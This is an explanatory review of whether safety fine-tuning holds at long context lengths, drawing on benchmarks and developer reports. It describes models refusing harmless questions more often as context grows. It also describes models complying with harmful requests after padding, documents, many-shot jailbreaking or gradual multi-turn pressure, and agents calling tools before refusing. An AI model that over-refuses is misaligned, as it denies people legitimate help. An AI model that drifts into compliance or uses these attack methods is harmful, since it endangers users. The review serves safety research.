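# Safety fine-tuning at full context length: whether it is needed, what it costs, and the cheaper alternatives

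## How safety training works and why context length might matter

Safety fine-tuning teaches a language model to refuse harmful requests and to act on values its developer has stated. It happens after the model has learned to predict text from a very large corpus, and it mostly uses short examples, each with a request, a good answer and sometimes a worse answer for comparison. In use, the same model may work through a whole archive of documents or spend hours on a programming task. Developers therefore need to know whether safety behaviour learned on short text persists over long text, or whether they must also train for it at long lengths.

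A token is the unit of text a model reads and writes, about three quarters of an English word. The context is everything the model can read when it produces its next token, including instructions, documents, earlier turns and its own past output. The context window is the largest context the model accepts. *Thus Spake Long-Context Large Language Model* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey, reports that the longest open-source context window grew from 2,000 tokens in April 2023 to 2 million in February 2024.

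By late 2026, leading models typically had context windows of about a million tokens, or roughly 750,000 English words. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* lists 1 million for Anthropic's model. TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra* lists 1,050,000 for OpenAI's, of which up to 922,000 can be input, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists the same limits for the previous model. Google's Gemini 4 Neon accepts a million, according to Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model* (2026). Kimi says the same of its K3.1 Pro, a leading model with downloadable weights.

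Training examples are much shorter than context windows. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Long Context Alignment with Short Instructions and Synthesized Positions* that most datasets for teaching models to follow instructions contain short instructions. They worked with Tülu V2, a widely used public dataset, and truncated every example at 4,096 tokens, as its creators had done. An example of that length fills about 0.4 percent of a million-token window.

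### The order of training

Developers build a model in stages, and the order matters here because it decides which lessons the model learns at which length.

The model is first pretrained to predict the next token over trillions of tokens of text, in fairly short sequences because the compute needed for attention rises steeply with length. Context extension continues the same kind of training on longer sequences. Supervised fine-tuning then trains the model to reproduce example responses, which usually include the first refusals it is trained on. In preference optimization, the developer supplies pairs of responses and trains the model to make the preferred one more likely than the rejected one. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own responses, which are scored, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The order of the last two stages is sometimes reversed.

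Developers usually introduce long inputs during context extension, before any dedicated safety training. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a typical case: continued pretraining on about 194 billion tokens extended the window from 4,000 to 64,000 tokens, and the later stages inherited that window. Upstage used the final 0.9 trillion tokens of Solar Open 2's pretraining to extend its window to 1 million tokens, according to the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026). Some models are advertised with context lengths they were never trained on. *TuringLLM* (2026) reports training directly on contexts of up to 128,000 tokens and reaching 256,000 and 512,000 by extrapolating the position encoding, without further training.

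Few developers publish the whole sequence with its lengths. An exception is the Swiss project Apertus, which releases its data and recipes along with its models. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026), in *Apertus 1.5*, give these stages for their model with 8 billion parameters:

| Stage | Material | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Continued pretraining | About 4 trillion tokens of text, images and audio | 8,192 |
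| Context extension | Long documents, synthetic long tasks, repeated pretraining data | 32,768, rising in steps to 262,144 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | About 159 billion tokens of example conversations, refusals included | 16,384 |
| Long-context supervised fine-tuning | About 35 billion tokens, mostly short examples and long image or audio inputs, with some long text tasks | Up to 262,144 |
| Reinforcement learning | Problems with checkable answers | No long documents |
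| Preference optimization | Preferred and rejected responses | No long documents |

A final stage trains this model on the project's published charter of values. The supervised stage uses training sequences of 16,384 tokens, each of which can hold several examples. The text examples the team carried over from this mixture into the next stage average only about 1,700 tokens.

The Apertus mixture contains 3.7 million text examples, of which 13,765 come from a dedicated safety dataset. The team rewrote the responses in that dataset because the originals refused some harmless requests and occasionally answered dangerous ones. The team also added a long-context stage, because fine-tuning at 16,384 tokens had damaged the model's ability to find information far back in its context. For this stage they built 2,679 text tasks, between about 65,000 and 262,000 tokens long, that ask the model to count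 words in a document, restore the order of shuffled sections, or find a planted fact. Apertus 1.5 was therefore fine-tuned at full length, but none of these new tasks involved refusing a request.

However, Xu and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning and preference optimization both improved the model's scores on long-context tests, although neither stage used long documents. They suggest that gains on short contexts carry over to long ones. The long-context tests measured capability, so they do not show whether refusals carry over too.

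Practice varies. The *Phoenix-VL 1.5 Medium Technical Report* (2026) describes a multilingual model that also handles images, whose supervised fine-tuning mixed regular and longer sequences. The report again gives capability as the reason for the longer sequences, which were meant to preserve the model's long-context ability. The developers also mixed in about 10 percent of pretraining data, partly to retain safety.

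### Attention and position

Two features of the transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, give reasons to suspect that length could matter for safety.

The first is attention, the operation by which a model draws on earlier text. For each new token, an attention head (one of many such units working in parallel) compares the current position with every position before it and gives each a score s. It then turns the scores into weights:

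wᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

The head's output is the average of the information at all positions, weighted by w. Because the weights sum to one, a token can gain weight only if other tokens lose it. Suppose that one token of a safety instruction has a score of 5 and every other token has a score of 0. With 100 other tokens, the safety token receives exp(5) / (exp(5) + 100), or about 60 percent of the weight. With 10,000 other tokens, it receives about 1.5 percent. Dilution is this decline in safety-relevant text's share of the context and of the model's attention.

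The arithmetic shows only a risk, because scores can change. If the instruction's score rose from 5 to 9.6, it would again receive 60 percent of the attention among 10,000 tokens, since the score needs to grow only with the logarithm of the length. A model can learn to separate relevant from irrelevant text by that much, but short safety examples may not teach it to, because a modest difference in scores is enough in a short context. Some newer designs also change the calculation. In Solar Open 2, only a quarter of the layers use this form of attention, and the rest compress earlier tokens into a fixed-size memory.

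The second feature is how the model handles position. The scores above ignore word order, so the model needs another way to represent where each token is. Many models use rotary position encoding, which groups the components of each vector being compared into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position index, its number in the sequence. When the head compares two tokens, the rotations partly cancel, so position affects the score only through the difference between their indices.

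Suppose a pair of dimensions rotates by 2 degrees per token, and two vectors would point the same way without rotation. At positions 130 and 100, the vectors are 60 degrees apart, so the pair contributes cos 60° = 0.5 to the score. At positions 50,130 and 50,100, the angle and contribution are the same. Rotation therefore affects the score between a request and an instruction 30 tokens apart in the same way wherever they appear in the text.

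Large distances between tokens are harder for a model to handle. The pairs rotate at different speeds, and with common early settings (a rotary base of 10,000 and 128 components per head) the slowest needs about 54,000 tokens for a full turn. In training sequences of 4,096 tokens, that pair rotates through only the first 27 degrees. Liu and colleagues attribute the failure of such models on longer text to the slower pairs, which reach angles that didn't occur in training because they never completed a full turn. Context extension addresses this by slowing the rotation and training on longer text. The Apertus team raised the base from 500,000 to 4 million as the window grew.

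After that repair the model can handle large distances in general, but its safety examples still cover only small ones. Wu and colleagues found that all distances between tokens in Tülu V2 lie between 0 and 4,096 before any manipulation. Fine-tuning on such data gives a model no practice in connecting a request with a rule 200,000 tokens earlier, so the model has to rely on what it learned about long text before it was trained to refuse. Upstage removed position encoding from Solar Open 2 altogether, arguing that rotary encoding ties a model to the lengths it saw in training. This removes one obstacle to long contexts, but it does not ensure that behaviour learned from short examples will carry over to long ones.

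### Three kinds of long context

"Long context" covers situations that differ a good deal from a safety point of view.

A long document, such as a contract, a codebase or a medical file, arrives all at once, and the model didn't write it. The user's request usually comes before or after it. The document may have nothing to do with safety, may contain harmful material, or may contain instructions hidden by an attacker.

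In a conversation with many turns, each of the model's replies joins the context and serves as a precedent for the next. A user can therefore approach a harmful request in small steps, none much worse than the one before. Gradual change in a model's behaviour over a long conversation or task is known as drift. Training data can contain few conversations with many turns, even when total length is not an obstacle. For example, only about 30,000 of the 3.7 million text examples in the Apertus mixture have three or more turns.

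An agent's rollout is one complete run of a model on a task, including its tool calls and their results. A person may write a few sentences at the start, and nearly everything after that comes from the model and its tools. According to Anthropic's documentation, all output for a turn, including extended thinking, counts towards the window. Upstage gave Solar Open 2 its million-token window to hold entire rollouts. When Anthropic introduced Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it described the model as staying focused across millions of tokens in long tasks and improving its work with its own notes. A task of that size does not fit even in a million-token window, so some of its history can be kept only in condensed form, and a safety instruction from the beginning could be lost unless something restores it.

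Rollouts also change what a model has to refuse. In a chat, the harm is usually in the answer, and a refusal takes a sentence or two. An agent may do harm through one action among hundreds, such as deleting files or using a password it found, when no user has just asked for anything. Short training examples that pair a request with a refusal resemble this situation least.

### What it means for safety to hold

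Safety training holds at a given context length if the model judges a request the same way regardless of the surrounding text, unless that text gives a reason to judge it differently. A model that declines to explain how to make a nerve agent when asked directly should also decline after 300,000 tokens of unrelated court records. Safety training also fails to hold if the model starts refusing harmless questions in long contexts, even though the higher refusal rate looks reassuring.

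The exception for relevant text is necessary because context often determines how a request should be answered, and a model that ignored it in those cases would be less safe. "Write the next function" is a harmless request in most codebases but a harmful one in a codebase that contains ransomware. A question about lethal doses may need a different answer after an hour of conversation about despair than it would alongside a hospital's pharmacy manual.

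The definition is easiest to test with padding, which is text added to an input only to make it longer. The researcher puts the same request into contexts of different lengths and counts any change in the response as a failure, since padding is no reason to respond differently. Tests with real documents and conversations are more realistic but harder to interpret, because the content changes along with the length and someone has to judge whether a different answer was justified.

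A model that performs well on long text may still be unsafe there. Liu and colleagues distinguish weak extrapolation, in which a model can still predict text beyond its training length, from strong extrapolation, in which it can still carry out real tasks there. Researchers use the term length generalization when a behaviour learned at one context length holds at longer ones. A model can have this for retrieval but not for refusal, so it might find a single sentence in a million tokens and still answer a request that it would have refused in a short chat.

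### Four views

Researchers have measured refusals weakening as contexts grow, and there are four broad positions on how developers should respond. The first is that they should train on safety examples as long as the contexts the model will meet in use. The second is that short examples are enough, because a model that already handles long text will learn from them what to refuse and apply that at any length. The third is that developers should simulate length with less compute, for instance by leaving gaps in the position indices of a short example so that the model processes it as if it were spread over a long span. The fourth is that they should correct the model at run time, with reminders in the context, limits on its internal activations, or a separate classifier that checks inputs and outputs.

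## How safety behaviour changes as the context grows

In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards are less reliable in long conversations than in short ones, and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. In OpenAI's example, the model may correctly point a user to a crisis hotline when they first mention suicidal intent, but after many messages over a long period it might give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented.

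OpenAI's admission is significant evidence because the company can observe real conversations on a scale that outside researchers can't. However, OpenAI didn't give a failure rate, say at what length the decline begins, or identify its cause. The amount of text, the user's persistence, or the precedent set by the model's earlier replies might weaken safety training.

### Agents with padded tasks

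Padding separates the effect of length from these other causes. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) used it to test agents on tasks from AgentHarm, a benchmark that measures whether an agent will carry out harmful jobs that need several steps and tools. One task is to make a fake video of two politicians and post it online as real. The tools only simulate real services.

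AgentHarm's public test set has 44 distinct tasks in eight categories, such as fraud and disinformation, and each task comes in four versions. Hadeliya and colleagues used the easiest version, which spells out the steps and names the first tool to call, so that length rather than task difficulty would limit the agents' scores. They also ran harmless tasks for comparison. For each run they scored how much of the task the agent completed, and a judge model, which did not take the padding into account, decided whether the agent had refused.

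The padding ran from 1,000 to 200,000 tokens and was of four kinds:

- tokens drawn at random
- passages of fiction unrelated to the task
- Wikipedia articles and textbook passages on the task's general subject
- descriptions of other tasks, with an instruction to ignore them

The researchers placed it either before the task description, where it resembled a history of earlier work, or after it, so that the agent had to look back across the padding to find its instructions. With random tokens after the task, the four models behaved quite differently:

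| Model | Context window (tokens) | Refusals of harmful tasks | Score on harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 1 million | Rose from about 5% to about 40% at 200,000 | Fell from 80% to 40% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 2 million | Fell from about 80%, by a disputed amount | Fell to zero at 200,000 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 128,000 | Dipped slightly up to 50,000, then jumped near the window's limit | Fell by about 10 points |
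| GPT-5 | 400,000 | Stayed very high up to 150,000 | Stable up to 10,000, the longest length tested |

The paper's abstract and results section disagree about how far Grok 4 Fast's refusal rate fell. The abstract reports a drop from about 80 percent to about 10 percent at 200,000 tokens, while the results section reports that the rate halved, which would put it at about 40 percent. The direction of the change is clear, but neither figure is a reliable measure of its size.

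The kind and position of the padding also mattered. GPT-4.1-nano completed harmful tasks most often when the padding was fiction and least often when it consisted of other tasks. Both GPT-4.1-nano and Grok 4 Fast deteriorated more slowly when the padding came before the task than after it. However, these comparisons used the task-completion score, so they reflect the agents' ability to do the tasks more than their willingness to refuse.

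The timing of refusals matters for agents, unlike chatbots, because an agent that calls tools before refusing may already have done part of the damage. In a small share of cases, the agent made at least one tool call before it refused, and that share grew with context length, especially for Grok 4 Fast.

The experiment has other limits. Random tokens look nothing like the code and tool output that fill a real agent's context. Hadeliya and colleagues also tested the models through commercial interfaces, whose own safety filters may have produced some of the refusals.

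### Lost safety or lost capability

The refusal rates are much harder to interpret because the models also got worse at harmless tasks. Grok 4 Fast refused fewer harmful tasks at 200,000 tokens, but by then it could no longer complete tasks, whether harmful or harmless. GPT-4.1-nano's refusals rose eightfold while its score on harmless tasks halved. That rise may not reflect greater caution, because a model that has lost track of its instructions may decline to continue, and a judge may record that as a refusal. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of these refusals.

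A rough calculation suggests that, as its context grew, GPT-4.1-nano became less capable and also refused harmful tasks more selectively. Its score on harmful tasks fell to about a third of its original level, and the share of those tasks that it did not refuse fell from 95 to 60 percent. If length halved its ability on every task, and refused tasks score nothing, its score should fall to 0.5 × 0.60 / 0.95, or about 32 percent of the original, which is close to the measured result. But the inputs are coarse, and growing caution would not explain why the model refused less often at 800,000 tokens than at 200,000, even though its capability had fallen further.

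A longer context can make a model decline even harmless questions. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) gave five models an invented reference work about fictional star systems, guilds and creatures, in versions from 2,000 to 512,000 tokens. Some questions stated a false fact, such as the wrong diameter for a star, and asked the model to confirm it. A good answer would correct the mistake. Claude Haiku 4.5 declined none of these questions at 2,000 tokens, 70 percent at 64,000 and 90 percent at 128,000. Claude Sonnet 5 declined 15 percent at 2,000 tokens and 79 percent at 512,000. Gemini 3.5 Flash changed less, from under 1 percent to 25 percent over the same range.

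An inability to find the facts doesn't fully explain this. At 64,000 tokens, every model in Eliav's test still answered at least 98 percent of simple recall questions correctly. Claude Haiku 4.5 could therefore find almost any fact in the text at that length, yet it declined most questions containing a false statement. The test measured capability and honesty, not safety, but it shows that refusal rates can rise for reasons unrelated to harm.

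Conversation over several turns can instead make models less likely to abstain. In *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) presented the possible answers to clinical questions over several turns instead of all at once. Across 17 models, this reduced both accuracy and how often models abstained when the suggested answers were wrong, by up to 30 percent on average and 65 percent in some models. Models that had at first abstained then switched to right and wrong suggestions at nearly the same rate, so they became more willing to answer without getting better at judging when they should.

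A refusal rate at one length therefore means little unless the researcher also reports how the model handles comparable harmless requests at that length. This applies to reassuring results too. GPT-5 kept refusing harmful tasks with 150,000 tokens of padding, but Hadeliya and colleagues stopped testing it on harmless tasks at 10,000 tokens because of the cost and because its results had been stable. At 150,000 tokens, it may well have still distinguished harmful tasks from harmless ones, but it could also have refused both.

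### Requests about long documents

In ordinary use, the text surrounding a request is usually related to it. *LongSafety* (Lu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tests this situation with 1,543 cases that each pair a document with a short instruction. The documents average 5,424 words, or roughly 7,000 tokens, which is less than 1 percent of a current million-token context window.

To collect the cases, 46 annotators searched the web for documents using safety keywords such as "money laundering" or "self-harm". They could combine several related documents into one context. For each context they wrote three instructions that might draw out an unsafe answer, such as a request to summarize ways of obtaining personal information for illegal use. Lu and colleagues kept the instruction most likely to succeed and discarded cases in which the document, keyword and instruction didn't match. Because this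 process selected difficult requests, the benchmark's failure rates don't estimate how often models fail in everyday use.

Three instances of GPT-4o mini graded each response. One listed the risks in the instruction, another summarized the document, and the third used both to decide whether the response was safe. Together they correctly judged 92 percent of 500 test responses. The summary helps avoid false alarms, because a response that repeats an attack method from the document to explain a defence can be safe.

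Of the 16 models tested, only the two from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 series gave safe responses in more than 55 percent of cases. When Lu and colleagues gave the models the same instructions without the documents, every model did better. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the scoring was stricter with documents. With a document, they ran each case twice, placing the instruction once before the document and once after it, and counted the case as safe only if both responses were safe. Without a document, they scored only one response per case.

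If a model's two responses are independent and each is safe with probability p, both are safe with probability p², which gives an estimate of how much this stricter rule matters. The last column below squares the scores without documents to show what the long-context scores would be if the documents had no effect. Two responses to the same request usually agree, so the rule's real effect is probably smaller.

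| Model | Safe without document (%) | Safe with document (%) | Expected from the stricter rule alone (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 89.9 | 77.7 | 80.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.0 | 76.8 | 88.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 76.9 | 51.6 | 59.1 |
| GPT-4o | 73.7 | 40.4 | 54.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 72.2 | 31.3 | 52.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 55.6 | 25.9 | 30.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.2 | 13.4 | 55.1 |

The scoring rule could explain most of the decline in Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 70B, but not the decline in Llama 3.1 8B, which had the second-best score of the eight open-source models without documents and the second-worst with them. A model's safety on short requests was a poor guide to its safety on the same requests with a document attached.

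Confusion is a less likely explanation here than in the agent tests. To produce an unsafe response, a model generally has to understand and carry out the instruction, so a confused model would tend to score as safer. The content of the documents also matters, not just their length. In 400 cases, Lu and colleagues replaced the document with random words or with a document on a different safety issue, keeping the length the same. All four models they tested this way were least safe with the original, relevant document.

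They also varied the length of 200 long documents by cutting each one down to its most relevant paragraphs and then adding the rest back in stages. Two Llama 3.1 models became steadily less safe as the text grew. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini became much less safe with the first 500 words and changed little after that. So for the GPT models, the presence of relevant material seems to have mattered more than the amount of text.

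In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) tested models on contexts of up to 64,000 tokens. They found that models refuse less often when they must infer a harmful aim from scattered text than when the request states it openly. At 64,000 tokens, the models still responded safely to about 95 percent of the openly stated requests.

### Conversations under pressure

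In a long conversation, unlike a context filled with padding or a document, a user can keep pursuing a harmful goal. Salmani and Lewis (2026) simulated this with three open models in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*. One copy of each model played the persistent user, and a second copy replied as the assistant. The user opened by asking either for medical advice that should come from a professional or for help with building a weapon. A separate classifier, Llama Guard, labelled every reply safe or unsafe.

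In the shorter experiment, each side produced two alternative messages at every turn, and Salmani and Lewis followed every branch up to the assistant's sixth reply. The number of branches doubles with each message, so they could not continue this way for long. For the longer experiment they sampled 2,500 unbranched conversations for each model and request, and ran them up to the assistant's 51st reply. The percentage of safe replies fell in every case:

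| Model | Medical advice: replies 1, 6 and 51 | Weapon construction: replies 1, 6 and 51 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90, 46, 28 | 100, 55, 38 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 100, 43, 22 | 100, 61, 44 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 85, 38, 15 | 100, 52, 36 |

GPT-OSS-20B lost 44 points on the medical request over the first six replies and only 18 more over the next 45. Six replies usually amount to a few thousand tokens, which is well within the lengths that developers use for safety training, so unfamiliar length can't be the main reason for the early decline.

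*TAF-MED* (2026) reports a similar pattern in even shorter conversations. It covers 4,000 conversations, each with three user messages, in which the user declares an intention to treat themselves. Models gave unsafe guidance in 26 percent of first replies, 63 percent of second replies and 53 percent of third replies. About a fifth of the conversations that were unsafe at the second reply were safe again at the third.

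In longer conversations, earlier turns may keep a model's replies unsafe. Salmani and Lewis noticed that the simulated user's messages became milder over time, while the assistant's replies kept getting less safe. If the assistant had been reacting only to the latest message, its replies should have become safer again. Salmani and Lewis suggest that earlier concessions stay in the context and make further ones more likely. This is plausible but not certain, because a message that Llama Guard labels safe can still pursue the harmful goal indirectly, and because guardrail models like Llama Guard miss more unsafe content in long inputs. *LongGuard* (2026) reports that such models detected 50 percentage points less unsafe content on average at 32,000 tokens than at 250.

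The study also has no control in which the user makes the request only after 50 turns of harmless conversation, so its results don't separate the effect of length from the effect of pressure. It tested three fairly small open models on two requests, so the rate of decline may differ in the leading commercial systems.

### Reports on newer models

Developers' own tests suggest that the leading models have improved since OpenAI's August statement. Two months later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) described a new test set of long conversations about suicide and self-harm, based on real situations and chosen because models were likely to fail on them. OpenAI estimated that its latest models remained over 95 percent reliable in longer conversations, and said that the updated GPT-5 maintained its reliability better than its predecessor as conversations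 grew longer. This is the most direct evidence of progress on the problem OpenAI admitted in August, but it covers only one subject, and OpenAI had just concentrated its training on that subject.

Later figures are harder to use because they lack baselines. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) reports that new training and policies improved safe responses by 50 percent in long conversations about suicide and self-harm, and by 16 percent in those involving danger to other people. The 50 percent improvement could mean a rise from 40 to 60 percent safe responses, or from 60 to 90 percent.

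OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), from the same month, does give scores for extended conversations with simulated users who adapt to the model's replies. On self-harm, 84.2 percent of GPT-5.1 Instant's messages complied with policy, compared with 97.6 percent for GPT-5.2 Instant and 91.3 percent for GPT-5.5 Instant. On mental health, GPT-5.5 Instant scored 99.9 percent. These scores average all of a model's messages, early and late, so they can hide the decline that OpenAI had described. A model that gave 45 safe replies and then five unsafe ones would score 90 percent on that conversation.

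The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the model resists jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) much better than GPT-5.6 Sol did, "including across longer trajectories". It also reports gains on conversations about self-harm and violence in which no single message reveals the user's intent. In the multi-turn jailbreak test, OpenAI measured robustness against the number of attempts an attacker makes, which is useful for judging misuse but doesn't show whether the model is less robust in its fiftieth reply than in its first.

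Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 also reports different results on short and long tests. Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, but it did about as well as Mythos 5 in conversations with several turns.

For agents, the most relevant recent evidence is an observation from OpenAI's internal use of a model built to work on its own for very long periods. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models were worse at remembering instructions over long rollouts, and that training for better recall of instructions over long rollouts produced a model that stayed aligned for longer.

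## The case for training at deployment length

Models behave most reliably on inputs that resemble their training examples, and long contexts are unlike most of the examples used in safety training. The case for full-length training (safety fine-tuning on examples as long as the contexts in deployment) starts from this mismatch. If a developer wants a model to refuse a harmful step 200,000 tokens into a task, the argument goes, safety training should include tasks of that length.

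Supporters of full-length training argue that to respond safely to a long document, a model has to detect a harmful passage among thousands of harmless ones and take it into account in its answer. Short safety data teaches the model what to refuse, and general long-context data teaches it to work with long text, but they argue that neither gives it practice in doing this. They therefore reject the reply that learning the two skills separately is enough.

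*LongSafetyBench* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) offered some early evidence for this view. The researchers put irrelevant text before multiple-choice safety questions and gave them to Llama 2 7B, whose context window they had extended to 16,000 tokens by rescaling its position encoding. The model's scores fell as the text grew longer. But rescaling can damage a model's general ability to read long text, so the drop may not be specific to safety.

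In a second, more telling experiment, the researchers hid a sentence about the best thing to do in San Francisco in long documents and asked GPT-4 Turbo to find it. The model found the sentence when it recommended eating a sandwich in a park, but when the sentence recommended robbing a bank, the model was much more likely to reply that the document contained no such information. The model's ability to find information in long text therefore didn't extend to harmful information, although overlooking a suggestion to rob a bank isn't dangerous.

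They also found that Gemini 1.5 Pro ranked first on a short-context safety leaderboard but sixth of ten models on their long-context test, while Llama 3.1 70B ranked seventh on the leaderboard and third on their test. The tests differ in more than length, so the rankings would probably have differed somewhat even if length had no effect. Still, a developer who tests only short prompts could miss a safety weakness that appears only in long contexts, and Hadeliya and colleagues note that earlier safety evaluations used short prompts.

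### The LongSafety training set

The most direct test of the argument comes from the same team's later paper. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LongSafety*, built a training set of about 17,000 examples with an average length of 40,900 tokens. It shares its name with the benchmark by Lu and colleagues but is a separate project. Each example consists of a long context, a request and a safe response, and the researchers sorted the examples by where the harm lies:

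| Where the harm lies | Examples | Contexts | Requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only in the request | 9,968 | Encyclopedia entries, legal web pages, medical chapters, ordinary conversations | Misleading, risky or professional questions |
| In part of the context | 5,500 | Unrelated text with harmful statements planted in it | Questions about those statements |
| Throughout the context | 2,000 | Many conversations in which the assistant gives bad answers | One more request of the same kind |

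For the first group, the researchers usually started with an existing question and looked for a context to go with it. In one task, a model picked keywords from a safety question, and the researchers retrieved the matching Wikipedia introductions. In another, they placed 10 to 30 ordinary conversations before one that raised a safety issue. For legal questions, they used the web pages the questioner had linked to, and for medical licensing exam questions, they added the most relevant chapter of a medical reference book. One task started instead with a controversial political topic proposed by GPT-4, and the request asked for reasons to hate it, in the voice of a group it affected.

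For the second group of tasks, they inserted harmful statements into texts of 4,000 to 100,000 tokens, at depths spaced 5 percent apart. In half of these tasks, the model answers a question about a single planted statement. In the other half, the text contains both harmful and morally sound statements, and the model must name only the harmful ones.

The third group imitates many-shot jailbreaking, an attack that fills the context with conversations in which an assistant complies with harmful requests, so that the model continues the pattern. For each example, the researchers took 10 to 200 conversations from a public preference dataset, using the responses that human raters had rejected. They then added a final conversation with the preferred response, to teach the model to break the pattern.

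Huang and colleagues acknowledge that this third group is small because long, wholly harmful texts are hard to collect. They also focused on long inputs with short outputs. The set therefore covers documents and conversations much better than agent rollouts, in which the model writes much of the context itself.

### Results on six models

Safety training at deployment length may need only a modest number of long examples, which strengthens the case for it. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned six open models, with between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, for 1,000 steps of 8 examples each, so each run used at most 8,000 of the 17,000 examples. In an earlier paper, they had trained two models for 500 steps on a smaller set of long safety examples. InternLM2.5 7B made most of its improvement in the first 200 steps, while Llama 3 8B improved more in the next 300. Huang and colleagues concluded that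 a small amount of long safety data can make a large difference.

However, the models trained on shorter examples than the average of 40,900 tokens suggests. The researchers capped training inputs at 32,000 tokens, and 38 percent of the examples exceed that, so the models could not train on them in full. If those examples were all cut to 32,000 tokens, the average would be nearer 23,000. The cap is about 3 percent of the context window that OpenAI lists for GPT-6 Astra. The experiment tests whether training on longer examples helps, but only with inputs far shorter than the full context length of current deployments.

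The team tested on LongSafetyBench, which has 1,201 multiple-choice questions in ten tasks. Most questions have four options, typically a misunderstanding, an answer that misses the relevant information or its harmfulness, an answer that recognizes the harm but is still unsafe, and a safe answer. The score is the percentage of safe answers, averaged over the tasks. In the main test, the team limited inputs to 32,000 tokens by cutting text from the middle of longer ones. They then repeated the test with limits of 64,000 and 128,000 tokens.

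| Model | Before, 32,000 limit | After, 32,000 limit | Gain at 32,000 | Gain at 64,000 | Gain at 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.2 | 50.6 | 7.4 | 3.4 | 1.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 48.8 | 52.2 | 3.4 | 7.6 | 8.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 51.4 | 66.5 | 15.1 | 15.0 | 15.0 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 36.7 | 42.8 | 6.0 | 7.5 | 8.2 |
| InternLM2.5 7B | 40.9 | 47.2 | 6.3 | 6.0 | 5.6 |
| InternLM3 8B | 48.4 | 56.3 | 7.9 | 7.2 | 7.5 |

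Every model improved at every length, and average scores on general capability tests rose for both short and long inputs. After training, Qwen2.5 7B scored higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 60.7. That comparison favors Qwen, because its training examples came from the team that made the test and partly from the same tasks.

Multiple choice is also a weak test of how a model behaves when it writes its own answer. Lu and colleagues criticized LongSafetyBench for this, and Huang and colleagues list it as a limitation. In their first paper, Huang and colleagues trained InternLM2.5 7B on multiple-choice questions like those in the test, and its score rose from 43 to 73. In their second, they trained it on written responses, and its score rose by only 6 points. Much of the first gain may have come from practice with the format, though the training tasks and settings also differed in other ways.

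A better sign is that the models improved on kinds of task they hadn't practised. Huang and colleagues report that Qwen2.5 7B gained 23 points on new tasks and 3 on familiar ones, and that the other five models also gained more on new tasks. One familiar task seems to have been counted as new. Five of the ten test tasks appear in the training set, but the published averages add up only if four count as familiar and six as new. The misplaced task is probably many-shot jailbreaking, which the team's earlier training set lacked. Counting it as new wouldn't account for Qwen2.5 7B's result. The model scored 80 on that task before training, so even a perfect score afterwards would leave an average gain of more than 23 points on the other five new tasks.

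It is less clear that all of this improvement is in safety. One of the new tasks gives the model a crime novel and asks what crime a character committed, how he did it and how he could escape the law. The benchmark counts only a refusal as safe, although people who read detective fiction ask such questions for harmless reasons. A model that had only become quicker to refuse anything related to crime would therefore score higher on this task. The capability tests would expose a model that refused everything, but they aren't designed to detect one that refused harmless questions about crime. Some familiar tasks reward answering instead. The medical task, for example, counts a correct exam answer as safe, so it mainly measures capability.

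### Long examples compared with short ones

These gains show that the training helped, but not that the examples had to be long. To test that, Huang and colleagues made a short version of their training set with the same questions and responses but without the long contexts. They mixed each version in equal parts with examples of up to 32,000 tokens from LongAlign, a public set of general long-context data. They did the same with two widely used short safety datasets, HH-RLHF and BeaverTails. All scores below are for the 32,000-token test.

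| Training data | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 43.2 | 51.4 |
| HH-RLHF and general long data | 44.7 | 52.3 |
| BeaverTails and general long data | 46.4 | 50.8 |
| LongSafety without contexts, and general long data | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| LongSafety with contexts, and general long data | 54.5 | 63.7 |
| LongSafety with contexts only | 50.6 | 66.5 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that a developer can't achieve long-context safety simply by combining short safety data with general long-context data. Their results support long training less strongly than this conclusion suggests. The full version beat the short one on both models, but the short version achieved most of the improvement. It gained 7.2 of the full version's 11.3 points (64 percent) for Llama and 7.6 of 12.2 points (62 percent) for Qwen.

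The remaining gaps, 4.1 points for Llama and 4.6 for Qwen, are also fairly uncertain. With about 1,200 questions, a score near 50 percent has a standard error of about 1.4 points, and the difference between two independent scores has a standard error of about 2 points. Each gap is a little over twice that. Testing both models on the same questions probably makes the comparison more precise, but each condition has only one reported score, and another training run could give a different gap.

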